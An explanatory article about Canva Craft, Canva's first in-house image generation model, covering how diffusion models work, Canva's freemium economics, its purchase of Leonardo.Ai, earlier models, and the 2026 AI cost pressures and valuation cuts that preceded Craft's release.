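# Canva Craft: Canva's first in-house image generation model

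## Canva and the basics of AI image generation

Canva Craft is an image generation model, a program that turns a written description into a picture. The design company Canva released it on 22 October 2026. Canva Research, the company's in-house AI laboratory, built Craft with researchers from Leonardo.Ai, an Australian image generation company that Canva bought in 2024. Craft plans a composition before it renders the picture. Canva says the training data includes millions of design templates made by people. Canva built the model largely because its users want designs they can keep editing and most of them pay nothing.

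### Canva and its users

Canva is a Sydney company founded by Melanie Perkins, Cliff Obrecht and Cameron Adams. Perkins is its chief executive and Obrecht its chief operating officer. Canva's fact sheet, *Key Company Information*, dates the founding to 2012 and the product's launch to 2013. The product is a browser-based design program for people with no design training. Someone who needs a café menu usually searches a library of ready-made menus, picks one, types over the sample dishes and adds their own photograph. These ready-made, editable designs are called templates, and Canva has millions of them.

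Canva ended 2025 with 265 million monthly users, 20 percent more than a year before, and 31.2 million paid users, according to Conrad's article *‘We’re Still Only 1 Percent of the Way There’* in the business magazine Inc. About 12 percent of users therefore pay. Annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of active subscriptions, was $4 billion.

This arrangement is called freemium. A free version attracts users, some of whom later buy a subscription. The investment research firm Sacra says the large free user base is deliberate because Canva wants as many people as possible to use the product. It lists the one-person Pro plan at $119 a year. Pro buyers mostly want the larger content library, more storage or a way to work with several other people. The Business plan costs $20 per person per month and includes higher limits on AI use.

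Gordon (2026) reported in Fortune's *Canva debuts a new suite of agentic tools* that when Canva introduced new AI tools in April 2026, free users were to get the company's basic AI and a small number of credits for premium models, with paid tiers costing up to $100 a month. Gordon also cites an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that ranked Canva third worldwide among generative AI web products by monthly users, behind Google's Gemini and ahead of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The ranking probably overstates Canva's position a little, because many people open the site to edit a template and never generate anything.

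### How a diffusion model turns a prompt into a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney as examples. A diffusion model starts from random noise, which looks like the static on an untuned television, and removes the noise step by step until a picture remains.

The model learns to do this from real images with noise added. A training program adds random noise to an image in small steps until nothing of the original remains. At various steps, it gives the noisy image to a neural network, which has to predict the noise. Because the program added the noise, it has the correct answer and can adjust the network after each wrong prediction. Over a very large number of images, the network becomes good at separating noise from picture, whether the picture is slightly grainy or almost gone.

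Generation runs the other way, starting from a grid of random noise that contains no picture. The network still predicts the noise in the grid, and the program removes part of what the network predicted and passes the slightly cleaner result back to it, repeating this dozens of times. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the method, describes the process as a gradual refinement of coarse structure into fine detail. For a picture of a lighthouse, the early steps would form a pale upright shape against a dark background, and the late steps would add the windows and the texture of the stone. Different starting noise leads to a different lighthouse, so the same prompt can give a new picture every time.

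The prompt enters at each of these steps. A second network, the text encoder, converts the words into lists of numbers called an embedding. Inside the denoising network, components known as cross-attention layers let the features of the emerging image interact with the features of the text, and so the prediction of what counts as noise shifts towards a picture that fits the description. Developers can also set how hard the text pulls, through a number called the guidance scale. In the usual technique the network makes two predictions at each step, one without the caption (call it *a*) and one with it (*b*), and the program uses

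*a* + *q* × (*b* − *a*),

where *q* is the guidance scale. At *q* = 1 this is simply the captioned prediction. A larger *q* exaggerates whatever difference the caption made, which ties the picture more closely to the prompt and tends to reduce variety.

Most such systems denoise a compressed version of the image rather than its pixels, so each step needs less computation. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) explains that a separate network called an autoencoder first learns to compress images into a much smaller set of numbers. After the denoising, the autoencoder expands the result into a full picture.

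### Misspelled words, misplaced objects and unwanted changes

A diffusion model renders text as patches of light and dark that resemble the lettering in its training images, whereas a word processor draws each letter correctly from a font. The embedding often captures the meaning of a phrase better than its spelling, and compression can blur small print further. An error that nobody would notice in the leaves of a tree can turn a word into gibberish.

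Placement fails for a related reason. Suppose the prompt asks for five candles with the tallest on the left. A basic diffusion model keeps no list of objects and no count of them. The arrangement emerges during the early steps from the starting noise and the pull of the text, and the later steps mostly sharpen what is already there. If four candles have formed by then, the finished picture will probably show four beautifully lit candles. (Craft's separate planning stage is Canva's answer to this problem.)

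When a user likes a picture but wants one thing changed, such as a candle, a basic model can't alter only that part. It makes another picture, either from new noise or from the old picture with some noise added, and every part of the image passes through the network again. A face may come back slightly different, or a logo may lose a stroke. Developers can reduce these unwanted changes by adding protections to the basic method, such as masking off the areas that must stay the same.

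By 2026 the leading image generators had overcome much of this. The best evidence on text and placement comes from Everypixel, which has some interest in good results because it offers several of the models it tests. In *Best AI Image Models 2026*, published in Everypixel's journal, Rebules (2026) writes that garbled text and wrong object counts are becoming less common among the top models. In May 2026 four professional evaluators at Everypixel examined 34 images from OpenAI's GPT Image 2, covering 13 kinds of task. They gave the model an average of 9.8 out of 10 for following the prompt and judged nine of the 13 kinds ready for professional use without retouching. Images containing text were among its strongest areas. The sample was small, with fewer than three images per kind of task on average.

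Everypixel's larger test, in August, measured overall quality. Thirteen production professionals made 863 blind choices between pairs of images covering 48 commercial scenes. The images included real photographs and the output of three models. When choosing the more plausible photograph, the evaluators picked the real one over GPT Image 2's image only 51.7 percent of the time, a margin too small to distinguish from an even split.

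The remaining weaknesses matter to a design company because posters and menus are often dense and need exact layouts. Rebules lists crowded scenes as a weak point of GPT Image 2 and says dense spatial compositions can drift in Qwen Image 2, another of the models tested. A third, Grok Imagine, is less reliable for exact layouts. Even so, the general models had become good enough at such work to worry Canva. Citing one person with knowledge of the situation, Weinberg and Palazzolo (2026) report in *Canva Hits AI Speedbump on Costs, ChatGPT Competition* that more Canva users turned to ChatGPT after OpenAI released an image model in April 2026 that was better at things like posters.

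The evidence on unwanted changes is thinner, since it comes from the companies selling the models. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) promised that the model follows editing instructions "more reliably across multiple turns" than its predecessor, which leaves room for failures. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) went further, saying that characters, products and brand details stay consistent as the user edits. Ideogram, a rival developer, says its version 4.6 leaves the rest of the image untouched through repeated edits. Editing has plainly improved, but it is hard to tell from announcements like these how often a leading model still changes something it should have left alone.

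### Flat images and layered designs

An image can be awkward to edit even when its text is spelled perfectly. For example, a flyer might advertise a school fair on Saturday 12 June in white lettering over a photograph of a playing field. If the school moves the fair to 19 June because rain is forecast, one digit in the image has to change.

If the flyer came from an ordinary image generator, it is a flat image, a single grid of pixels with no parts that can be moved separately. The 2 in "12" is a cluster of white pixels among green ones. The file doesn't record that those pixels form a digit, what typeface they imitate, or what grass would be behind them. To change the date by hand, someone has to paint over the 2, fill in the missing grass and find matching lettering. Or they can ask a model for a corrected version, but then they have to check the whole flyer, because the model may also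 have changed the headline or the school's crest.

A layered design keeps its parts as separate objects. The photograph is one object and the date is another, stored as text with a font, size, colour and position. The user can click on the date and change a 2 to a 9, and the photograph and crest stay exactly as they were. Canva's templates work this way, so layering matters more to Canva than to a company whose users only want a picture to look at. *Canva launches its own design model* (Mehta, 2025) reports that Canva described a model from October 2025 as producing editable layers and objects, where earlier models produced flat images.

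The photograph in the flyer is still a flat image inside its layer, so moving a goalpost in it would be as hard as in any other flat image. Any design program can instantly flatten layers into a single picture, but separating a picture into layers is harder. The software has to work out which pixels belong together and invent whatever the front objects were hiding. Canva sells a feature for this, Magic Layers, which it launched in March 2026. When it announced a collaboration with the AI company Anthropic, Canva said people had used the feature more than nine million times.

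That figure comes from the seller and counts all uses, including any that disappointed. But the complaint behind it is familiar outside Canva too. Forrester's *Canva Recasts Itself As An AI Platform For Enterprise Work* reports that marketers find AI tools can produce a first draft quickly, but the rounds of review afterwards remain painful. Those rounds are mostly changes like the one to the flyer.

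### Why the cost of each image matters

Correcting the flyer costs Canva almost nothing if the user types a 9 into a text box, but asking a model for a new version means running the model again.

Running a trained model to produce an output is called inference. Training is a large upfront expense, while inference adds an expense with every request. In an interview for *AI was supposed to power Canva’s next act* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Derek Hernandez, an analyst at the data firm Pitchbook, compared training to everything it takes to build a Ford pickup truck and inference to the petrol and the mechanic. In a diffusion model, the inference expense comes from denoising. Each denoising step runs a large neural network at least once, so a picture that takes forty steps needs about twice the computation of one that takes twenty. If a user tries five prompts before getting a usable picture, the service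 has to generate five pictures.

Ordinary software has no comparable expense. Once a company has written a design program, each additional user adds only a little storage and network traffic. The cost of serving one more user, which economists call the marginal cost, has been close to zero for subscription software. Hernandez called this much of the industry's "secret sauce" and said that AI is taking it away. The Next Web's *Canva’s backers cut $7.1bn from its valuation* (2026) applies the point to design tools, saying that every AI-assisted image now has a computing cost.

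A service whose users all pay can pass on the cost of generating images, but Canva's freemium model depends on free users costing it very little. Its $4 billion of recurring revenue comes to about $15 a year for each of its 265 million monthly users, free and paying, and that $15 also has to cover all its other expenses. Canva does not appear to have published its cost per image. As an illustration, if each of its 234 million free users made ten images a month at one cent each, the cost would be about $280 million a year, or 7 percent of recurring revenue. At four cents each, it would be about $1.1 billion, or 28 percent, so a difference of three cents per image could determine whether Canva can afford its free tier.

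A company can contain the expense by rationing free use, as Canva does with its credits, or by charging heavy users more. According to Gordon's April article, Canva was also exploring how to run AI on users' own devices. A company can also accept the loss if enough free users subscribe because they like the AI tools. Obrecht said in December 2026 that Canva had not reached that point, after a year in which AI costs forced it to slow the release of new features. He told Gordon (2026), in *Canva admits it 'jumped the gun' on AI*, that the company had tried to add AI to its freemium business but it "just didn’t fit" with such an enormous free user base.

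The other course is to make each image cheaper, and owning the model helps. A company that rents a model from an outside laboratory pays the laboratory's price for every image, including those that free users discard. If it runs its own model, it still pays for the computing, but it can shrink the model or cut the number of denoising steps to suit its users. In April, Obrecht had already told Gordon that with 265 million people using Canva's services every month, "we have to own our models".

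## 2022 to 2025: outside models, the purchase of Leonardo.Ai and the first models of its own

### Text to Image and its suppliers

Canva's first image generator, Text to Image, used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that the London company Stability AI released in August 2022. Stability AI let anyone download the trained model and use it commercially, so a company with enough computing power could run its own copy. Canva began testing Text to Image in September 2022, according to DIYPhotography's *Canva now lets you use AI text-to-image generator directly in the editor*. Canva made a few changes to the model, added safety filters and built its own interface.

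Canva fully launched the feature in November, when the company had about 100 million users. *Deploying a Text to Image Model with Amazon SageMaker and Amazon Rekognition*, from Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, says that Canva ran the model on SageMaker, an Amazon service for training and running AI models, and extended the feature to all those users in less than three weeks. Amazon was promoting SageMaker, but the speed is plausible because Stability AI had already trained the model, which was the slow and expensive part.

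Free users could make pictures too. DIYPhotography gives the limit as 100 a day, while the headline of PetaPixel's *Canva Adds a Free and Unlimited AI Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) describes the tool as unlimited. Even 100 a day was generous, since at an illustrative one cent per image, a free user who reached that limit every day would have cost Canva $30 a month. Few people can have wanted that many pictures, but the offer suggests that Canva was not yet very worried about inference costs.

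Canva told PetaPixel that software checked each prompt entered into the tool for terms likely to produce unsafe imagery, then checked the finished picture for adult content, hate and abuse. Canva used Rekognition, another Amazon service, to analyse the pictures and avoid reviewing them by hand.

In 2023 Canva gathered its AI tools into a suite called Magic Studio, which included an image and video generator called Magic Media. Over the years Canva also used models from Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, a German company that several of Stable Diffusion's creators founded in 2024. Using several suppliers let Canva adopt better models soon after they came out. But competitors could use the same models, and the suppliers had built them for pictures in general, not specifically for menus or slides. OpenAI also became a rival, as some Canva users later turned to ChatGPT to make posters.

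### Leonardo.Ai before the sale

Leonardo.Ai launched in December 2022, a month after Text to Image opened fully. Startup Daily's *The price of AI* names its co-founders as JJ Fiasson, Jachin Bhasme and Chris Gillis. Fiasson was chief executive. Goldman's (2024) *Canva plans to acquire an AI startup criticized for generating deepfake porn* reports that Leonardo also started out on Stable Diffusion. The two Sydney companies were therefore building on the same model for a while.

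Canva and Leonardo built quite different products on it. Canva's generator was one feature of a design program, while Leonardo's whole business was making images, and its users had more control over the result. They could start from a rough sketch, make short videos, or train a custom model on their own pictures, which would help a game studio, for example, keep a character looking the same across scenes. Canva said at the time of the purchase that Leonardo had more than 19 million registered users, who had made over a billion images in 18 months, or roughly 50 per account. That user count includes people who signed up once and never returned, so it isn't comparable with Canva's monthly figures.

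Critics had attacked Leonardo because people could use it to make deepfake pornography (fake sexual images of real people). This was a sensitive issue for Canva, which had promised to screen every prompt and picture. Leonardo had tightened its systems by the time of the sale, but Goldman questioned whether that would be enough to keep Canva out of trouble.

Leonardo said little about its training data. Its press team told Dataconomy that the models learned from "licensed, synthetic, and publicly available/open source data". Almost any collection of images would fit that description, including pictures copied from the open web without their creators' permission.

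### The purchase

Canva announced on 29 July 2024 that it would buy Leonardo. The start-up had been raising another round of funding as an alternative to the sale, according to *A match 'made in heaven'*, an article in the Australian business publication Capital Brief.

Neither company disclosed the price. The best estimate comes from documents from Blackbird Ventures, a Sydney venture capital firm that had invested in Leonardo and was Canva's largest shareholder. According to Startup Daily, the Australian Financial Review found that Blackbird had valued its Leonardo stake at A$29.7 million in June 2024, which implied a value of about A$320 million (roughly US$210 million) for the whole company. A Blackbird spokesperson confirmed that the sale price was higher but didn't give a figure.

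The estimate depends on the size of Blackbird's stake in Leonardo. A$29.7 million is a little over 9 percent of A$320 million, but several outlets had reported that Blackbird held 20 percent. If both the A$29.7 million and the 20 percent were right, Leonardo would have been worth only about A$150 million. However, Capital Brief had reported that Blackbird valued its stake at A$60 million, which at 20 percent would value Leonardo at A$300 million. Although the reports disagree about the stake, they give similar values for the company. With the spokesperson's confirmation, A$320 million is a reasonable lower bound.

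Investors had valued Leonardo at around A$121 million when it raised A$47 million in December 2023. About seven months later, Canva paid at least two and a half times that much. Leonardo's investors took Canva shares as payment, while the founders took shares and some cash. The investors would gain further if Canva's value rose before its stock market listing, which many people then expected within a year or two.

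Canva said it bought Leonardo mainly to use the company's technology in Magic Studio and to strengthen Canva's own research with Leonardo's 120 researchers, engineers and designers. All of them, including the executives, moved to Canva. Canva also promised to keep investing in Leonardo's separate website. In a statement in PetaPixel's *Canva Acquires Generative AI Platform Leonardo, Continuing its Expansion* (2024), it described its larger aim as "building the world’s leading design AI technology".

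Leonardo's team was probably more valuable to Canva than its existing model. Canva could have rented the model, as it did with other suppliers' models, but it needed experienced people to train the next one. Capital Brief's *Canva to buy Leonardo.Ai en route to IPO* similarly described the deal at the time as a purchase of AI know-how as well as a way to gain users. Canva already had a research and development team, which had been building Magic Studio since 2023, and Leonardo's staff were to work alongside it, according to InnovationAus' *Canva buys local GenAI startup Leonardo.AI*.

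The purchase also raised the question of whether Canva would give Leonardo its users' designs to train on. Canva said it would not share users' content with Leonardo unless they opted in, according to TechFinitive's *Canva acquires Leonardo.Ai to supercharge AI toolbox*.

### Phoenix and Dream Lab

The purchase included Phoenix, which Leonardo had launched in June 2024. It was the first foundation model Leonardo had trained itself, meaning a large, general model that can be used in many products. Capital Brief calls it the first foundation model built by an Australian company. With Phoenix, Leonardo no longer had to rely on Stable Diffusion and could choose what its model should be good at.

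Canva said in a press release that Phoenix followed prompts unusually closely, put accurate text into images and could produce finished work on the first attempt. These strengths suited a design company, but the release gave no test results to support them.

In October 2024, about three months after announcing the purchase, Canva introduced Dream Lab, the image generation tool through which its users now reach Craft. Dream Lab was the first tool Leonardo built for Canva, and it ran on Phoenix. According to TechRadar's *Canva unveils new image generator* (2024), it could make up to 15 kinds of graphic, including illustrations and 3D renders. It could also make photorealistic portraits and pictures with several subjects. Users could supply an existing image as a reference, which Canva said made the results more reliable. For example, someone who already had one illustration for a brochure could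 use it to guide the next, instead of describing its style in words.

Dream Lab still made flat images, so Phoenix's better spelling reduced the need for corrections but did nothing to make them easier.

### Lucid Origin

Leonardo's team also produced Lucid Origin, which turns a text prompt into an image. By October 2025, Canva was using it to generate complete images and smaller design elements, according to technology journalist Ken Yeung's article *Canva’s New Design Model and AI Assistant* in The Letter Two.

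Yeung writes that Canva gained Lucid Origin through the purchase of Leonardo, which could mean that the model already existed in July 2024. But Leonardo's researchers more likely finished it after joining Canva, since Canva's announcement that month mentioned only Phoenix. In that case, Canva owned an image model from its own staff at least a year before Craft, although *Canva launches Craft* (Hale, 2026) describes Craft as the company's first publicly available one.

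By April 2026 Canva had added its own name to the model, calling it Canva Lucid Origin, and was promoting it as much faster and cheaper than comparable frontier models. Canva also had similar models for other image tasks. Proteus transfers the style of one image to another, and I2V turns a still image into a video.

### The Canva Design Model

In October 2025 Canva released a different kind of model, the Canva Design Model. It produces layered designs for social media posts, presentations, whiteboards and websites, and Canva trained it on its own design library, according to Storyboard18's *Canva rolls out new AI features, including editable design generation*.

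Robert Kawalsky, Canva's global head of product, explained the reasoning to TechCrunch. Canva had begun with diffusion models that made flat images. Later models, which Kawalsky called omni models, can edit a flat image skilfully when the user describes the change in words. But users still had to "prompt" their way to "the final result", which is hard in a visual medium. For instance, a user can drag down a headline that sits slightly too close to a photograph in a second, but explaining the distance to a model takes longer, and the model may move the headline too far.

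Danny Wu, Canva's head of AI products, made the same case to The Letter Two. Wu said that a picture in a Canva design is an ordinary component of the editor, so a user who dislikes it can make it warmer or brighter with the usual controls instead of repeatedly rewriting a prompt. Wu also said that presentations and websites are too substantial to finish in one short generation, because people want to go back and add to them.

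The argument is strongest for those longer formats. A flat picture of a website has no working links, and a presenter can't type new figures into a flat slide. Layers matter less for a single decorative image, and some changes are easier to ask for in words. For example, separate layers would not help much in turning a summer street into a winter one, because nearly every part of the picture would need repainting. Kawalsky accepted that the newer models edited flat images well, so Canva's objection was mainly to making people do all their editing through prompts.

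In 2025, Canva had one model for arranging designs, the Design Model, and another for making pictures, Lucid Origin. The Design Model handles structure, style, the spatial relationships between elements and consistency with a company's brand. It did not replace Lucid Origin, because a design that needs a new photograph of a harbour still needs an image model to generate it. Craft later brought planning into image generation, but like Lucid Origin, it outputs a flat image.

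Canva disclosed little about the Design Model's technology. Wu called the model medium-sized, much smaller than the largest language models, and said Canva had not tried to build a general system for conversation or programming. The company did not release benchmark results or the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), so at launch there was little public evidence for its claim that the model understood "the complexity of design".

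The model could also reduce the income of designers who earn money from their work on Canva, because users may stop paying for their designs if AI can make similar ones. Wu said it was understandable to be a bit nervous, but argued that the tools would let designers produce more. In 2023, Canva had set up a $200 million fund to pay royalties to designers who agree to let it train AI on their work. The royalties give those designers some income from the new models, but they may not make up for lost sales.

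The Design Model was still in use in April 2026, when it powered a feature for changing a single headline, image or font without altering the rest of a design, according to Constellation Research's *Canva revamps its platform with Canva AI 2.0*.

### From Leonardo to Canva Research

By then Canva had a research division called Canva Original Research and Exploration (CORE). According to Capital Brief's *‘Biggest transformation yet’*, the division had more than 120 people and was "seeded" by the purchase of Leonardo. By October 2026 Canva was calling its AI laboratory Canva Research.

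CORE's 120 people did not all come from Leonardo, which also had 120 staff when Canva bought it. Leonardo's total included designers and engineers, and some employees presumably stayed with its website, which Canva had promised to keep running. Canva does not appear to have published how many of its researchers came from Leonardo.

According to Capital Brief, CORE's first generation of models took more than two years to develop, but by April 2026 the division could train, test and release a new model in as little as a month. Canva had owned Leonardo for only about 21 months by then, so work on the first generation must have begun before the purchase, either at Leonardo or in Canva's older research team. The article drew on a Canva press release and briefing, and the one-month figure is a best case. A team can also move much faster when improving an existing model than when building its first.

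Liz Miller, an analyst at Constellation Research, thought Canva's early investment in Leonardo brought it a strong image model and, just as importantly, a research team that became the foundation of its AI strategy. In an April article in Fortune, Gordon also credited Canva's acquisitions with helping it produce its own models. Gordon mentioned Simtheory and Ortto as well, but Canva had bought those two only the week before, so of the three only Leonardo can have had much influence on models already in use.

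People from outside Leonardo also shaped the research. In February 2026 Canva bought MangoAI, an American start-up, and appointed its co-founder Nirmal Govind to the new post of Chief Algorithms Officer. Mitchell (2026), in *Canva buys Cavalry & MangoAI, appoints algorithms chief*, reports that the post covers AI research and model development, which overlaps with the work Leonardo's researchers were doing.

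### Leonardo's part in Craft

Leonardo's researchers helped develop Craft, according to a report by the trade publication The AI Insider, which 송 (2026) cites in *캔바, 디자인용 자체 이미지 모델 ‘크래프트’…구도·글자를 먼저 설계한 뒤 그린다*, an article for the Korean news site Wikitree. Fiasson, Leonardo's former chief executive, was Canva's head of generative AI when Craft came out and spoke for the company about the model. He said Craft did especially well at work that needs perfect layout and text, and that it also rendered people and landscapes with surprising quality.

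Fiasson probably oversaw the project, since an image model is a form of generative AI. But a job title and a launch statement are not enough to determine who designed the model, who made the main technical decisions, or whether Leonardo's researchers led the work or joined a team that others ran.

송 reports that Canva designed and trained Craft from scratch, which would mean that the researchers did not build it by continuing to train Phoenix or Lucid Origin. Canva wanted Craft, like Phoenix, to follow prompts closely and spell correctly. The researchers could still have reused training software and image collections, or avoided methods that had failed before. Some reuse is likely when the same people build several image models in a row, but Canva does not appear to have said how much of Leonardo's earlier work went into Craft.

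## April to September 2026: the cost of AI forces Canva to slow down

### Canva AI 2.0

Canva launched Canva AI 2.0 on 16 April 2026. Earlier Canva tools each did one job, such as making a picture or a presentation. The new system took a request in ordinary language and carried out a whole project with AI agents, which are programs that choose their own steps and use other software to complete them. In an example from Gordon, Canva AI searches the web overnight for technology news, picks out the popular stories, then makes and schedules social media posts about them. The system could also draw on a user's material in Gmail, Slack and other services.

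Canva had spent two years rebuilding its platform for this, according to Capital Brief. Its engineers turned every feature into a function the AI could call, and added software to select the functions each request needed.

A request of this kind can cost Canva far more than a single picture, because Canva pays for every model run. For the news posts, the system might run a language model once to interpret the request, again to read the search results and again to write the captions, then run an image model for each post. Canva began with a research preview for the first million users who found the system on its homepage, less than 0.4 percent of its monthly users.

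At the launch, Obrecht said Canva was "fully IPO ready", in an interview quoted in Letter of Intent's *Public Commitment* (2026). An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on the stock market. Obrecht pointed to nine years of profit and 40 percent growth in 2025, and expected Canva to list in 2027.

### The April claims about speed and cost

Canva also had its own models to promote. It claimed in a press release, which TechIntelPro's *Canva unveils Canva AI 2.0* reproduces, that they were up to 7 times faster and 30 times cheaper than "comparable frontier alternatives". The release gave figures for three models:

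| Model | Task | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canva Proteus | Style transfer | 2 times faster | 23 times cheaper |
| Canva Lucid Origin | Image generation | 5 times faster | 30 times cheaper |
| Canva I2V | Image to video | 7 times faster | 17 times cheaper |

The headline speed came from I2V and the headline saving from Lucid Origin, so no single model achieved both. Obrecht gave a wider range in Infinity Compliance's *Canva’s Cameron Adams*, saying Canva's models were five to thirty times cheaper than frontier models. Some of Canva's other models therefore probably saved much less than these three.

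Canva did not name the alternatives or say what it counted as cost, so its claims are hard to check. An outside laboratory's price covers computing, a share of the training expense and some profit. If Canva compared that price with its own computing bill alone, part of the saving came from leaving out training and profit. "Comparable" could also mean only that the models do the same job, not that their pictures are equally good. Still, a small model built for one task can plausibly run at a small fraction of the cost of a large general one.

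### The August forecast

On 3 August the Australian Financial Review reported that Canva had cut its revenue growth forecast for 2026 by a third, from 30 percent to 20 percent. Revenue was still rising, but on a base of about $4 billion the lost ten percentage points come to roughly $400 million. Dina (2026), in *Canva's backers cut $7.1bn as the AI bill comes due*, gives second-quarter revenue as US$921.9 million, up 25.2 percent on the year before but below Canva's internal target. With that quarter above 25 percent and the whole year forecast at 20, Canva was probably expecting a weaker second half. (Four such quarters would make about $3.7 billion, less than the $4 billion of annual recurring revenue that Canva gave for the end of 2025, so the two figures evidently measure revenue differently.)

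The high cost of Canva's AI features affected its revenue, whereas high costs normally reduce only a company's profit. According to 董 in *AI应用公司毛利故事遭遇首次"体检"*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that relays reporting by The Information, Canva had expected the features to persuade more people to subscribe. When they proved too expensive to offer widely, Canva slowed the rollout and gained fewer subscribers than it had expected.

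Perkins told Osmonbekov that demand had "significantly exceeded" expectations. Canva decided to hold back the features while it rebuilt the underlying software, lowered the cost of each task and strengthened the business model. 董 reports that Obrecht told colleagues AI had sharply raised the cost of serving free users and that cutting AI costs had become far more important.

In December, Obrecht told Gordon that Canva had underestimated how much free users would use AI, but also that "the product quality just wasn’t there". Both explanations could be true if many people tried the tools for free and few went on to pay. Heavy use of a free service is weak evidence that people will buy it, though Perkins said the usage had "validated the demand".

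Perkins also said that Canva had cut the cost per task by nearly 90 percent since April, while people using the new Canva AI made three times as many designs as in the previous version. These figures don't show how much Canva's total AI bill changed, because the saving is measured from the launch of Canva AI 2.0 and the tripling from the version before it. Combining them would give a bill about 70 percent smaller, but that estimate also leaves out new users. Extending the tools from one million people to ten million would be enough to cancel a 90 percent saving. In early September, Gordon (2026), in *Canva's productivity push is starting to gain traction*, still described Canva as struggling to keep AI costs manageable.

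Canva might have faced similar problems to Figma, a publicly traded rival, if it had not slowed down. Figma kept offering free AI tools that were still in testing and paid for the inference itself. Its free cash flow margin, the share of revenue left as cash after expenses and investment, fell from 27 percent in the first quarter to 14 percent in the second. Figma also forecast slower growth, and its shares dropped by about 15 percent in a day. Canva's caution looks reasonable by comparison, particularly since it hopes to list its shares within a year or so.

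### Cheap models and expensive tasks

In April Canva was advertising models up to 30 times cheaper than the alternatives, yet by August its AI was too expensive to offer widely. Perkins said early that month that the average AI task cost too much and that Canva had relied too heavily on frontier models, according to 송, who cites Startup Daily. 董 adds that Canva's in-house models were not ready in time for the rollout, so the company had to use more expensive outside ones. Perkins's admission makes 董's account more credible, since it was awkward for a chief executive to make four months after promoting the company's own models.

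The reports do not identify the late models. Lucid Origin is very unlikely to have been one of them, because Canva was already using it in 2025. The April claims were about making images, changing their style and turning them into video, which was probably only a small part of what Canva AI 2.0 did. An agent also has to interpret requests, read documents and plan its work. That usually takes a large language model, and Wu had said in 2025 that Canva was not trying to build a general system for conversation. If a task costs 20 cents and images account for 4 of them, making the images thirty times cheaper would only reduce the total to about 16 cents.

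Canva may also have sent some image work to outside models because its own were not good enough. Some users were already turning to ChatGPT for posters. Canva does not appear to have published its AI costs by model, so it is hard to say how much each factor mattered.

The April figures could be accurate for each model and still be misleading about the cost of the whole product. Obrecht had said that the cheaper models let Canva power much of its service for free users, but it was the cost of serving those users that got out of control.

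### The valuation cuts

Investors soon lowered their estimates of what Canva was worth. Published figures differ because they come from separate valuations:

| Basis of valuation | Date | Earlier figure | New figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee share sale | August 2025 | – | US$42 billion | Gordon |
| Estimate by the venture capital firms Blackbird and Airtree | Reported 14 August 2026 | US$42 billion | US$34.9 billion | Dina, from the Australian Financial Review |
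| Canva's own independent valuation | Reported 14 August 2026 | US$38.9 billion, a year earlier | US$31 billion | Dina, from the Australian Financial Review |
| Estimate by the index company MSCI, from brokers' quotes | Reported by 8 December 2026 | – | US$27.5 billion | Gordon, from Capital Brief |

Blackbird and Airtree cut their estimate by US$7.1 billion, or 17 percent, which many headlines reported in Australian dollars as A$10 billion. Canva's independent valuation fell by US$7.9 billion, or about 20 percent. Dina describes the independent valuation as the price at which employees can sell their shares, although the August 2025 sale valued the company higher, at $42 billion.

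Startup Daily reported that Canva's valuation fell from $38.9 billion to $31 billion, while The AI Insider reported a fall from $42 billion to $35 billion. 송 noticed the difference and concluded that the exact amount needed checking. Both outlets were probably right, because Startup Daily's figures match Canva's independent valuation and The AI Insider's match the investors' estimate after rounding.

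Only the $42 billion figure in the table came from a sale of shares, which is presumably why Gordon was still citing it in September as the last known valuation. The others are estimates, and Canva lost no cash when they fell. But they affect what employees think their shares are worth and what investors might pay in a listing, which Canva was still planning for 2027.

AI costs probably don't explain the whole decline. Investors had been selling software shares for months because they feared competition from AI companies. By April, Adobe's shares had lost more than 30 percent in a year and Figma's almost 85 percent since its listing, while Obrecht said Canva's were still trading at the $42 billion valuation. Private companies' valuations change less often than public companies' share prices, so the August cuts may partly have been a late adjustment.

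### The resale of free credits

송, again citing Startup Daily, reports that fraudsters targeted Leonardo accounts in 2026, exploiting their link to Canva accounts to obtain free AI credits, which they resold. The scheme was known as "seat cycling". A seat is one person's place on a shared subscription, so the name suggests that they moved different accounts through the same seats and collected new credits each time.

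The trade extends beyond Canva. *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (Papp, 2026) describes fraudsters who offer access to leading AI models at a tenth of the usual price. They can charge so little because somebody else pays for the computing. Companies set free allowances on the assumption that most people will use a few credits and stop, but a reseller has a reason to use up every credit on as many accounts as possible.

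Canva does not appear to have published an estimate of its losses. Perkins and Obrecht attributed the August trouble to ordinary users, and there is no good evidence that fraud contributed much to the lower forecast.

### The economic case for an in-house model

Even without fraud, a few cents per image can add up to a large bill. The following illustrative calculation uses Canva's total of about 234 million free users a month, but the other usage figures and the image prices are assumptions.

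Suppose a fifth of free users, about 47 million people, generate images in a month, and each makes five designs and needs four images per design, including the ones they throw away. That comes to 936 million images a month. The table compares an outside model at 4 cents an image with an in-house model at one-thirtieth of that price, the best ratio Canva claimed in April. It also shows how many new subscribers Canva would need to cover the bill if each paid $119 a year for Pro and cost nothing else to serve.

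| Use | Outside model, yearly cost | New subscribers needed | In-house model, yearly cost | New subscribers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 936 million images a month | $449 million | 3.8 million | $15 million | 126,000 |
| Three times as many | $1.35 billion | 11.3 million | $45 million | 378,000 |

Canva had gained 4 million paying subscribers in the year before the April launch, according to Capital Brief. At 4 cents an image, it would need nearly 4 million more just to pay for free users' images, and nearly 12 million more if usage tripled. With the cheaper model, Canva could easily afford even the tripled usage.

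The table leaves out the cost of creating the in-house model. Startup Daily pointed out that development and computing remain large expenses. Canva's size helps because it can spread the development cost over more images. If development cost $100 million, spreading it over one year's images in the example would add about 0.9 cents to each, for a total of roughly 1 cent. A company with a tenth of Canva's volume would pay about 9 cents per image and would do better to keep renting.

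The saving also depends on quality. Repeated attempts reduce it, and if users give up and go to ChatGPT, Canva loses the chance to sell them a subscription. Outside laboratories can also reduce the saving by lowering their prices. An image model doesn't reduce the cost of the language models that run an agent, so it could solve only part of Canva's problem in August.

Canva released Craft ten weeks after Perkins announced the lower forecast, and said the model would give it more control over quality, speed and cost. Training an image model from scratch probably takes longer than ten weeks, so Canva most likely began the work before August.

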